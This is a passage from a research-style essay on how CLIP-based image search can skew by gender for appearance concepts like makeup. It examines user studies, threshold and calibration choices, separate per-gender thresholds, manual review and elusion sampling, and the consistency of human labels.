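In the CEO task, 62% of the concepts that VLSlice users identified concerned skin tone, age or features historically associated with gender, compared with 34% for plain-list users. Plain-list users were still fairly confident in their image sets, rating their coherence at 5.1 out of 7, while VLSlice users rated theirs at 5.6. But independent annotators found the plain-list sets clearly less coherent than the VLSlice sets.

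This is good evidence that people with technical training can mistake a single-gender set for a general appearance concept. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Slyman and colleagues say "many" without giving a count. The name "formal wear" is also only indirect evidence, since some participants may have noticed that everyone was a man and still thought the name good enough.

### Analysts with another question in mind

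An engineer who searches for "makeup" to test a face-recognition model, perhaps with a tool like AdaVision, has even less reason to think about gender than the people in that experiment. The situation that matters most in model testing is an analyst searching for makeup or a hairstyle when no one has mentioned bias, and none of these studies measured how many analysts notice a skew in that situation.

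The closest evidence concerns how well people interpret groups of pictures. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detector had often failed. Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms designed to find such failures, had produced 40 of the groups, and another 20 were random samples of the detector's errors. For each group, a participant described the kind of picture that seemed to make the detector fail, such as "broccoli on pizza".

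The researchers then tested the detector on other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those tested were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors.

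Participants were no more likely to describe a group correctly when most of its pictures fitted the description. Among the algorithms' groups, 60% of descriptions were correct when at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, compared with 61% overall. People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

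An engineer who searches for "makeup" and sees only women wearing it may likewise not consider that the pictures fit "women" equally well. This is an inference from the study, which used photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli and did not test whether people overlook gender.

### Ordinary searchers

Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, came close to testing whether ordinary people notice a gender skew unprompted. They showed 280 people in Britain, the United States and India grids of nine pictures from Google and asked for keywords describing each grid. They revealed only afterwards that the pictures came from a search engine, then disclosed the queries and asked people to rate how objective the results were, from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective). The table shows how many people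 gave a rating of 4 or lower, which the researchers counted as "not objective".

| Query | Gender shown in most pictures | People who rated the results "not objective" |
|---|---|---|
| "smart person" | men | 70 (25%) |
| "aggressive person" | men | 59 (21%) |
| "warm person" | women | 92 (33%) |
| "anxious person" | women | 60 (21%) |
| "hot air balloon" | neither | 28 (10%) |

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of participants raised no objection to the skewed results. Since 10% objected even to the balloon results, the other four queries drew only 11 to 23 percentage points more objections. Some of those may have had nothing to do with gender, because a person could reasonably object that a photograph can't show whether someone is smart. But people who gave a high rating may have noticed the skew and considered it accurate.

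Expectations seem to affect these ratings. People who scored higher for benevolent sexism (favourable but traditional views of women) were less likely to rate the results for "smart person" and "warm person" as not objective. These are the two positive traits in the table, and their results fit the traditional view that men are capable and women are kind. The researchers found no such relationship for the two negative traits, and only weak correlations in their fuller model of how people's attitudes relate to their perceptions.

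More people object when asked directly about bias, but many still don't. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed image search results to 2,179 people in the United States and asked how harmful any bias was. One set of examples included results for "professor style" that showed only men and results for "doctor" that showed only white men. Among people whose gender is marginalised in society, such as women, 69% rated the example they saw as at least somewhat harmful, compared with 45% of the others.

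The participants' explanations show how someone can see a skew without objecting to it. Kingsley and colleagues analysed 108 written answers from people who considered biased results harmless. The searches included "weddings", "babies" and "CEO" as well as those above. In 47 answers, people judged the search as a technical matter and accepted the results if they fitted the query. In another 31, they thought the results were diverse enough, often because they saw several races and overlooked other groups. Ten people said the results reflected reality.

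Some people even prefer results that match a stereotype. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, rearranged Google's results from July 2013 into sets of eight pictures with different proportions of women and men. American participants rated how well each set matched the occupation. They gave higher ratings to sets with more men for mostly male occupations, and to sets with more women for mostly female ones. The researchers adjusted for how professional, attractive and appropriate the people looked, so the preference does not seem to come only from better pictures of the expected gender.

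In another experiment, Kay and colleagues tested whether such results changed people's beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, looked at a rearranged set of pictures and made another estimate. On average, the second estimate followed

$$\text{second} = 0.074 + 0.803 \times \text{first} + 0.070 \times \text{share of women shown}$$

Someone who first guessed 50% would therefore answer about 48% after seeing only men and about 55% after seeing only women. The effect is small. The experiment measured it right after people saw the pictures, so it does not show whether the effect lasts or grows with repeated searches.

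Guilbeault and colleagues also ran a search experiment in their 2024 study. Looking for images of occupations strengthened participants' gender associations more than looking for written descriptions did. Neither experiment measured whether participants noticed the skew, but both suggest that people can absorb some of it from search results.

### Why a skew in "makeup" is harder to see than one in "doctor"

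None of these studies compared how often people notice a skew in results for "makeup" and for "doctor". The argument that the skew is harder to notice for "makeup" therefore rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence, though some evidence supports parts of it.

Searches for occupations and searches for appearance concepts probably differ most in what viewers expect to see. Many people know that plenty of doctors are women, so a page of only male doctors looks odd. Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations were quite accurate. Most viewers expect pictures of makeup to show women, so a page of women gives them no reason to suspect an error.

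That reaction is partly justified, because an all-female first page for makeup is very weak evidence of bias compared with an all-male first page for doctors. If half of the doctors in a large collection are women, a search that ranked doctors without regard to gender would fill the first 20 places with men about once in a million times. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, where 40 of the 440 makeup wearers are men, such a search would fill the first 20 places with women about one time in seven. On CelebA, where almost everyone with the "heavy makeup" label is a woman, it would do so nearly every time.

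People can rarely detect the bias from individual pictures. On an all-male page of results for "doctor", every man may be a doctor. But a search for makeup can return wrong pictures that look right. A woman without makeup can easily pass for one wearing a little, especially in a thumbnail, whereas a man without makeup would stand out on a page of women. People who judge results mainly by whether they fit the query, as many of Kingsley and colleagues' participants did, are likely to accept the woman's picture.

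When a search for people wearing makeup ranks men too low, they don't appear on the screen. A search for doctors can leave out women in the same way, but a viewer who knows that many doctors are women can notice their absence. Few viewers could say how many men in makeup a collection should contain, and an engineer exploring an unlabelled dataset may not know whether it contains any.

People can notice missing images more easily when they compare different sets of results. Kay and colleagues showed each participant only one set of results per occupation, because people who saw several might realise that someone had changed the gender balance. DeVos and colleagues describe how users found that Google's results for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly showed Black women, while its results for "professional hairstyles" did not. That bias concerned race, but the case shows that ordinary users can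 notice a skew in an appearance concept when they compare results from two searches.

People don't always notice bias in images, even when it is visible on the screen. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment with pictures used to train an emotion-recognition system. Every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, yet participants failed to notice the pattern. According to *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), which reports the research, they instead judged whether the system was biased by differences in its performance. Black participants, however, perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

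Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain why people miss the bias in makeup results, either. Women in formal clothes are common, yet many of the plain-list users in Slyman and colleagues' study put together a "formal wear" set with no women in it. People may also miss a skew in results for suits or glasses, even though most viewers know that both women and men wear them.

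## What changing the similarity threshold can and cannot do

Someone who notices skewed results can usually adjust the threshold without changing the model. Raising the threshold returns fewer images and lowering it returns more, but the images stay in the same order. Any threshold therefore gives the same list as a top-K search for some value of K.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and each group's scores for a query are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the women's average is 0.68 higher than the men's, which is about the size of the association that Hamidieh and colleagues found for "pretty" in OpenCLIP. The table gives the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

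| Threshold | Share of the collection returned | Women among the results |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 83% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 17% | 74% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 90% |

A stricter threshold makes the skew worse. Among images with a score of exactly $t$, the ratio of women to men is $\exp(0.68t)$, which nearly doubles with each extra standard deviation. This result depends on women's and men's scores having the same spread. If the men's scores varied more, the share of women could fall again at very high thresholds.

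Measuring precision and recall requires a collection in which some people have the attribute. In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 400 of the women and 40 of the men wear makeup. Suppose makeup raises the average score by 2 and being a woman raises it by 0.68. The averages are then 0 for men without makeup, 0.68 for women without it, 2 for men with it and 2.68 for women with it.

| Threshold | Images returned | Precision | Recall for women | Recall for men | Women among the results |
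|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 792 | 52% | 95% | 84% | 77% |
| 2 | 399 | 80% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 164 | 95% | 37% | 16% | 95% |

At a threshold of 3, nearly every result shows makeup, but a woman in makeup is more than twice as likely to appear as a man in makeup. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the two almost equally likely to appear, but nearly half of the results then show no makeup. Agarwal and colleagues also got poorer labels from the lower of their two cut-offs.

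At a threshold of 2, women's share of the results is close to their share of the people wearing makeup, but only because the results include 22 men without makeup.

A threshold used in building training data had a similar effect on the gender mix. DataComp, a benchmark for choosing training data, has a filter that keeps an image and its caption only if their CLIP ViT-L/14 similarity score is above 0.243. About 30% of pairs pass. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter and used Amazon Rekognition to label gender in about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, although men's share of the images rose only from about 59% to 62%. Among young people, girls and women were already the majority, and the filter favoured them.

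This filter compares each image with its own caption, whereas a search compares all the images with one query. Hong and colleagues note that images of some groups may come from websites with better captions, so CLIP's associations may not be the cause.

### Whether one score means the same for women and men

Using a single threshold means treating the same score as equally good evidence of a concept whether the image shows a woman or a man. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested related questions on 25,215 images from Visual Genome, a set of photographs with labels for objects and people. They kept 408 concepts that appeared in at least 50 images of each perceived gender. They tested CLIP ViT-B/32 and two systems that build on CLIP: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels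 every pixel.

For each concept, the researchers calculated average precision separately for images of men and images of women. This measure summarises precision over a whole ranking, and reaches 100 when every image that shows the concept ranks above every image that doesn't. All three models had sizeable gaps for some concepts. CLIP, for example, did better on neckties in images of men. The researchers also checked 1,412 images from MSCOCO. CLIP had a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction on both datasets for 20 objects, and Detic did for 15. Most of these differences were not visible in the average over all the concepts.

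These gaps are weaker evidence about thresholds than they seem. Average precision depends on how common a concept is, so a random ranking would score about 40 for makeup among the women in the example and 4 among the men. Neckties are rarer in pictures of women, so some of the necktie gap would probably appear even if CLIP recognised neckties equally well on everyone. Women are also ranked only against women and men only against men, so the measure can't show whether one gender's pictures get higher similarity scores regardless of the concept. Some of the necktie gap also arose because annotators had labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties.

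A second experiment measured calibration, which is more relevant to thresholds. If a calibrated model gives 100 images a 70% probability of showing a necktie, about 70 of them show one. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, and found that for many concepts it differed considerably between images of men and images of women. They measured this only for Detic and LSeg. CLIP's similarity scores are not probabilities, and the usual way of converting them doesn't work when an image can show several concepts at once.

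So the most direct evidence that a score can mean different things for women and men comes from models built on CLIP, not from CLIP itself. The measure also doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low for either gender, which is what someone setting a threshold needs to know. (The paper interprets a larger error for men as better calibration for men, so the direction of individual gaps is unclear too.)

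*Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows an error that a better threshold can correct. The researchers used CLIP to sort 11,299 frontal photographs by gender. They subtracted each image's similarity to a phrase about a woman from its similarity to the same phrase about a man, and labelled the image male if the result was above zero. With full faces, CLIP ViT-L/14 was right 95.5% of the time. With only the eyes visible, the scores moved towards "male", so the model labelled 98.8% of the men correctly but only 54.9% of the women.

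They then chose a new threshold on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.3%, increasing to 87.6% for women and falling to 82.5% for men. A classifier trained on the embeddings did only slightly better, at 86.2%. The new threshold corrected the shift in the scores, but no threshold can reduce the overlap between the women's and men's scores, which was greater than with full faces.

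### Separate thresholds for women and men

In the example without makeup, setting the threshold 0.68 higher for women than for men selects an equal share of each gender. This has the same effect as adding 0.68 to every man's score, so it changes how men and women rank relative to each other, which a single threshold does not.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose separate thresholds for decisions such as lending, and explained why the aim matters. Equal selection, which they call demographic parity, requires

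$$\Pr(\text{returned} \mid \text{woman}) = \Pr(\text{returned} \mid \text{man})$$

Equal recall, which they call equal opportunity, applies the requirement only to people who have the attribute:

$$\Pr(\text{returned} \mid \text{woman in makeup}) = \Pr(\text{returned} \mid \text{man in makeup})$$

A perfect search of the example collection would return 40% of the women and 4% of the men. It would satisfy equal recall but fall far short of equal selection. Whenever the attribute is more common in one gender, a search can satisfy both only by making mistakes.

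The table shows how much the aims differ. The men's threshold varies while the women's stays at 2, so the search always returns the same 357 women, 301 of them wearing makeup.

| Aim | Men's threshold | Men returned | Men in makeup returned | Recall for men | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 2.00 | 42 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Equal recall | 1.32 | 120 | 30 | 75% | 69% |
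| Equal selection | 0.43 | 357 | 38 | 94% | 47% |
| Equal precision for women and men | 3.05 | 7 | 6 | 15% | 84% |

Equal recall finds ten more men in makeup but also returns 68 more men without it. That may be worthwhile for an engineer who will check the pictures anyway, but not for an image search page. Equal selection is hard to defend here, since nine in ten of the men it returns wear no makeup. Equal precision moves the men's threshold in the opposite direction and loses most of the men in makeup.

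Hardt and colleagues found a similar ranking of costs when they applied such rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using race as the group. One threshold for everyone gave a lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity gave 92.8%, and demographic parity gave 69.8%.

They also considered a stricter aim, equalized odds, which also requires people without the attribute to be equally likely to be selected in each group. It reduced profit more than equal opportunity did, leaving 80.2% of it. In the makeup example, the men's threshold of 1.32 happens to achieve equalized odds, because makeup raises everyone's score by the same amount. If the model recognised makeup less well on men, two fixed thresholds generally couldn't achieve it. The search would have to include some borderline images at random, and its results for women would become as inaccurate as those for men.

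Using separate thresholds for women and men requires a gender label for every image in the collection. Setting them to equalize recall also requires a sample of women and men labeled for makeup. If the sample includes only 40 men in makeup, an estimated recall of 75% for men has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The thresholds would also need to be refitted for "beard" or "long hair", because the gap between women and men differs from query to query.

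An automatic gender classifier might label half of the men in makeup as women, as in the earlier example. The search would then apply the women's threshold to those mislabelled men and find only half of them, so true recall for men in makeup would be about 63%. Recall among the correctly labelled men would still be 75%, so the engineer would not notice the problem.

There is also an ethical objection to labels based on appearance. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues point out that such labels can misgender people, and argue that the people pictured should be able to supply and update their own labels. The objection seems stronger for separate thresholds, where the label helps decide whether a person's picture appears, than for an audit.

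Separate thresholds have helped in speaker verification, where a system checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), Jain and Wang set different thresholds for each gender and for children of different ages. At the same target rate of false acceptances, the system wrongly rejected fewer people in the groups that a shared threshold had penalised. No published study appears to have tried separate thresholds for appearance concepts in image search.

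### Calibrating the scores

Instead of moving the threshold, an engineer can convert the scores to a scale on which one threshold has a consistent meaning. The same raw score doesn't mean the same thing in every model. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) compared 37 vision-language models and had to calibrate a separate threshold for each.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the problem with six text-only embedding models. People rated 24.5% of a set of sentence pairs at 0.8 or higher for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Tacheny then used human ratings to fit a curve for each model, such as

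$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine and the numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between models. At a threshold of 0.8, the precision of the accepted pairs had ranged from 29% to 73%. After calibration it was between 79% and 86% for every model. The curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two results. The same calibration would leave the women and men in a top 100 exactly as they were.

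Calibrating each query separately has the same limit. *VIRO* (2026) sets a separate CLIP threshold for each label, using five sample images for each of 1,000 kinds of object, because CLIP is biased towards labels that were common in its training data. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) adjusts the confidence attached to each query's results and deliberately leaves their ranking unchanged. Such methods could help someone choose comparable thresholds for "makeup" and "beard", but they wouldn't move a man in makeup above a woman without it in the results.

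Different models may also need different calibration methods. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of everyday postures, found that dividing the scores by a single constant calibrated OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP fairly well but SigLIP less well.

Calibrating separately by gender changes the order of the results, but it can make recall less equal. In the makeup example, a woman with a score of 2 has a 56% chance of wearing makeup and a man with the same score has a 24% chance, because so few of the men wear it. A search that returned everyone with at least a 50% chance would use a raw threshold of 1.88 for women and 2.59 for men. It would find 79% of the women who wear makeup and 28% of the men who do, a wider gap than a single raw threshold of 2 produces.

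*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general example with a calibrated score and two groups, where 50% of the first group and 30% of the second have the attribute. At a threshold of 0.50, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but recall is 71.8% in the first group and 47.4% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its recall to 73.4%, but the share of its members without the attribute who are wrongly selected rises from 9.3% to 26.9%. Similar precision isn't guaranteed either, and *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that one threshold generally can't equalise precision across groups, even when the score is calibrated within each.

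Face-matching researchers have tried to avoid using group labels. *FairCal* (2021) sorts face embeddings into clusters and calibrates the scores separately in each cluster. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) replaces the clusters with a calibration that varies smoothly across the embedding space. Both methods are for checking whether two photographs show the same person. An engineer adapting them to makeup search would still need images labeled for makeup from every part of the space, and men in makeup might well fall into clusters of mostly women.

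### The wording of the query

A threshold that suits one phrase may not suit another with the same meaning. *PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) reworded queries about people and checked how many of CLIP's top 100 images stayed the same. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" kept 89 on average. Having a language model rewrite the whole query kept 64, and replacing both descriptive words with synonyms kept 63, although some synonyms may have changed the meaning slightly.

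The overlap for queries about women and for queries about men differed by only a few images. But these queries named a gender, as in "a photo of a young female academic", so the experiment doesn't show whether rewording "makeup" would change the mix of women and men.

Keeping only high-scoring images does not protect against the effects of prompt wording. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) found that many parts of photographs with high average CLIP similarity still had scores that varied widely across six prompts. One precaution is to average the embeddings of several phrases. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues averaged ten, their results were steadier than with a single phrase, but not consistently better.

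Another option is to compare how well each image matches the query with how well it matches a more general phrase. Johnson and colleagues tried ranking images by how much better they matched a specific description than they matched the object's name alone, after noticing that small changes to their CLIP search seemed to affect which images it returned. For makeup, an engineer could subtract an image's similarity to "a photo of a person" from its similarity to "a photo of a person wearing makeup", the correction that Hausladen and colleagues used to study bias. This changes the order of the images without gender labels, but it would not remove a link between women and the word "makeup".

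## What checking images by hand can and cannot do

A reviewer can look through the search results and delete the images that don't fit. In the threshold example, a threshold of 1 returned 792 images. Deleting the ones without makeup could raise precision from 52% to nearly 100%. Recall would stay at 95% for women and 84% for men, because deleting images doesn't recover any that the search missed. If someone has time to look at 792 images, a low threshold followed by review is therefore better than a high threshold alone.

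Checking by hand helps much less when the list of results is short. In the earlier search of 2,000 people, all 100 results show makeup, so a reviewer has nothing to delete. But the search left out 39 of the 40 men wearing makeup and 301 of the 400 women wearing it.

Review can lower recall, because reviewers reject some images that do fit. Grossman and Cormack (2021) explain in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, which is about searching documents for lawsuits, that overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Three successive stages that keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents they receive therefore keep 42% overall. At a threshold of 2, the makeup search found 75% of the women in makeup and 50% of the men. If a reviewer then recognised makeup on 95% of those women but 80% of those men, final recall would be 71% for women and 40% for men, and the gap would widen from 25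 to 31 percentage points.

### Sampling the images that the search left out

A reviewer can learn what a search missed only by looking at images it didn't return. A random 200 of the 1,900 unreturned images would include, on average, about four men and 32 women in makeup. If the collection has gender labels, the reviewer can instead draw all 200 from the 999 unreturned images of men, and would find about eight men in makeup.

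Each man in that second sample stands for about five unreturned men, so finding eight implies that the search missed about 40. The estimated recall for men is then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found} + \text{estimated missed}} = \frac{1}{1 + 40} = 2.4\%$$

which is close to the true 2.5%. The estimate is rough, though. With 95% confidence, finding eight is consistent with anything from about 20 to 75 missing men, or a recall between 1% and 5%. Finding four in the mixed sample is consistent with anything from about a dozen to more than 90.

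Checking either sample would probably reveal a failure this bad. But it couldn't reliably distinguish a search that misses ten of the 40 men from one that misses 20, because even a sample of 200 men would include only about two of the missed men in the first case and four in the second.

Sampling only men also depends on the gender labels. If a classifier had labelled half of the missed men as women, the search would appear to have missed only half as many men as it really did. A mixed sample avoids this problem, but the reviewer then has to judge gender as well as makeup.

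### Elusion tests in document review

Lawyers have used this check, called an elusion test, for years. When a company has to hand over relevant emails in a lawsuit, it can test its search by reading a random sample of the documents that the search left out or reviewers rejected. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how such a test works and how it can be misread. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, recounts in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of more than 590,000 leftover documents and found two that were relevant. He calculated an elusion rate of 0.08% and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. But with only two found in the sample, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from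 about 70 to 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed one new search term, which returned 28 documents. All were relevant, and none had been in the sample. A sample of one document in 250 would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, so the result fits the estimate of 530, although Favro took it as a reason to doubt the test. The result also shows that a well-chosen query can find more than a large random sample.

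A very poor search can have a low elusion rate. Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate below which the two sides might agree to stop looking. In the makeup example, the search missed nearly all the men in makeup, but they are only 39 of the 1,900 unreturned images, or 2.1%, just above that benchmark. Adding 1,000 landscapes to the collection would lower the rate to 1.3% without improving the search. Recall for each gender is the figure to report, since irrelevant images don't affect it.

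The usual sample size also provides less precision than it seems to. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field became oddly fixated on a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates the elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack warn that the margin of error for recall can be several times larger. They also warn about reviewers who know how the documents were previously classified. A reviewer who knows that the search didn't return an image may expect to see no makeup, so it's better to mix returned and unreturned images and hide their status from reviewers.

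Mixing them also helps avoid overestimating recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of document-review specialists, explains that an elusion sample alone can lead to this error, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. Otherwise, an image of a man in makeup that a reviewer wrongly rejected counts as neither found nor missed.

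### The cost when the attribute is rare

If a fraction $p$ of the unreturned images show the attribute, a reviewer needs to check about $3/p$ images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. For men in makeup in the example, $p$ is 3.9%, so the reviewer needs to check fewer than 80. If only one man in 1,000 wore makeup, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000. At that rate, estimating the number of missing men with a standard error of 10% would require finding about 100 of them, which means checking about 100,000 images.

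*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from fewer hand-labelled images. The method picks more of the images that are likely to affect the estimate, then gives them less weight to compensate. An image five times as likely to be picked as it would be under random sampling counts one fifth as much. On two large sets of labelled photographs, the method matched the accuracy of competing methods with as little as a tenth of the labels.

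To reduce labeling for rare categories, the method starts with only the highest-scoring images and widens the range in later rounds. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undercount what the search missed, but found that the gain in precision outweighed the undercount. That may not hold for gender gaps. If a model gives men in makeup low scores, the early rounds would leave out those images. An engineer could still reduce labeling somewhat by sampling high-scoring images heavily and drawing some from every other part of the ranking, for each gender.

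### Review that steers the next search

In the reviews described so far, the reviewer's decisions don't affect the ranking, but AdaVision, the model-testing tool mentioned earlier, uses its reviewer's decisions to choose which images to retrieve next. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues built it to find groups of images on which a vision model often fails (*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, 2023).

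A user types a topic such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to retrieve matching images from LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion image-text pairs. It runs the model under test on them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then picks up to three of the on-topic images, preferring failures, and averages their embeddings with random weights. The next query $q$ lies somewhere between that average, $q_i$, and the embedding of the topic's name, $q_t$:

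$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\, q_i + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\, q_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two and $\lambda$ is a random number from 0 to 1. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the search mostly looks for images like the ones the user marked, and when it is near 1, the search mostly repeats the original text search. Small classifiers move likely failures to the top and are retrained after each round.

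Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched only by the topic's name. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve participants found two or more separate weaknesses with the full tool, compared with one using the simpler version. The simpler version also lacked automatic labelling and suggestions for new topics, so we can't tell from the user study how much of the gain came from steering. A separate experiment on 12 topics isolated the effect of steering, and steering again found more failures than searching by name.

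These tests covered everyday scenes and objects such as bananas, bicycles and stop signs. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method finds people whom a biased search left out. By default, AdaVision would steer towards men in makeup only if the model under test failed on them. An engineer also needs a fresh sample to measure how often the model fails on makeup in general, since images chosen because it fails on them can't show that.

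### Whether the loop can leave its starting region

Each new AdaVision query lies between the original text and images the user has already seen. The search can still move some distance from where it started, because each round may retrieve slightly different images that influence the next query. But a kind of image that never appears can't influence the search. In the makeup example, the user could mark the one man in the top 100 and look for more images like that one. If the first results had shown only women, the search would probably have kept finding women.

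*SeeSaw* identifies the same problem in its system for improving CLIP searches with feedback. The labels come only from images near the earlier queries, and several sensible ways of using them made results worse than no feedback. The system therefore keeps the query close to the original text and takes into account how the whole collection is distributed. On difficult queries, this raised average precision from 0.19 to 0.46. The method helps with objects that CLIP ranks poorly, but keeping the query close to the word "makeup" could preserve the word's association with women.

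How many relevant images a loop can find depends on how those images are spread out. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) measured this for a search that spreads from each image to its nearest neighbours. For 13 of the object categories it handled best, such as ibises and monster trucks, 75–95% of the images belonged to a single connected group. After 2,000 labels, the search had found 68–84% of the images, compared with less than 4% for random sampling. Men in makeup may be less well connected, since their nearest neighbours could be men without makeup. *Active Search for High Recall* (2017) addresses such cases by dividing the collection into clusters and making the search explore all of them, including less promising ones.

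When a topic is exhausted, AdaVision also prompts the language model GPT-3 for new ones, with phrases such as "List some unusual varieties of" the object. Of the 34 participants who used the suggestions, 24 found them helpful. The engineer, or a language model prompted this way, could well suggest "men wearing makeup".

### Asking for the missing gender

The simplest check is to search again for "a man wearing makeup". A random sample of 100 men the original search didn't return would include about four in makeup, so even a fairly inaccurate query saves the reviewer time if its first 100 results include more than four men in makeup whom the original search missed.

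CLIP responds strongly to gender words. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) compared generated pictures with the queries "A male person" and "A female person", and CLIP's choices closely matched human labels. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) started from a phrase and generated images that CLIP scored as a close match. For "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images as men. When the phrase specified male or female, more than 99% of the images matched that gender.

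Neither experiment shows that CLIP can find a man in makeup. The word "man" might dominate the query and return men with bare faces, and no published study seems to have measured how often that happens. If the new query finds 15 more men in makeup, the original search missed at least 15, but if it finds none, there may be no more to find, or CLIP may have missed them both times. Only a random sample can help tell which.

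### How consistently people label makeup and hair

All of these checks assume that the reviewer can tell who is wearing makeup. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) tested how well people agree by having two annotators independently label 1,000 CelebA faces for all 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and checked whether the dataset's own labels matched within each pair.

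| Attribute | Disagreement between the two annotators | Contradictory CelebA labels on duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| No beard | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Blond hair | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| Wearing lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Heavy makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Brown hair | 28.4% | 7.4% |
| Straight hair | 36.9% | 8.8% |

The annotators agreed almost perfectly on glasses but disagreed about heavy makeup on nearly one face in five. Some of that disagreement is probably about the word "heavy", so the rate might be higher or lower if they were asked simply whether a person is wearing any makeup.

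Consistent labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues had two people agree on corrected labels for the 12 most consistent attributes, and found that 39% of the faces CelebA labels as bearded had no beard. They suggest that short facial hair made the label ambiguous. The corrected labels also differed from 4.2% of CelebA's "Male" labels. Men with heavy makeup are so rare in CelebA that a few women mislabelled as men could account for a good part of them. Heavy makeup was not labelled consistently enough to be among the 12 attributes. An earlier check of all 40 attributes, in *MAAD-Face* (2020), put the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%.

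Small errors matter a great deal when a sample has few genuine cases. Suppose a reviewer wrongly sees makeup on 2% of bare-faced men. In the sample of 200 men, that adds about four false cases to the eight real ones and raises the estimated number of missing men from about 40 to 60. A second person should therefore recheck every man marked as wearing makeup, which takes little time because there are so few.

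### Whether people judge makeup differently on men and women

More worryingly, reviewers may apply different standards to men and women. No published study seems to have tested this for makeup. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked for such differences in CelebA and judged that labels such as "Young" and "Attractive" depended on perceived gender. Men labelled "Young", for example, looked much older than women with the same label. Hair colour, bangs and glasses did not seem to have this problem, while the labels for straight and wavy hair were too inconsistent to judge. The study excluded attributes that fewer than 1% of either gender had, so its categories don't include makeup.

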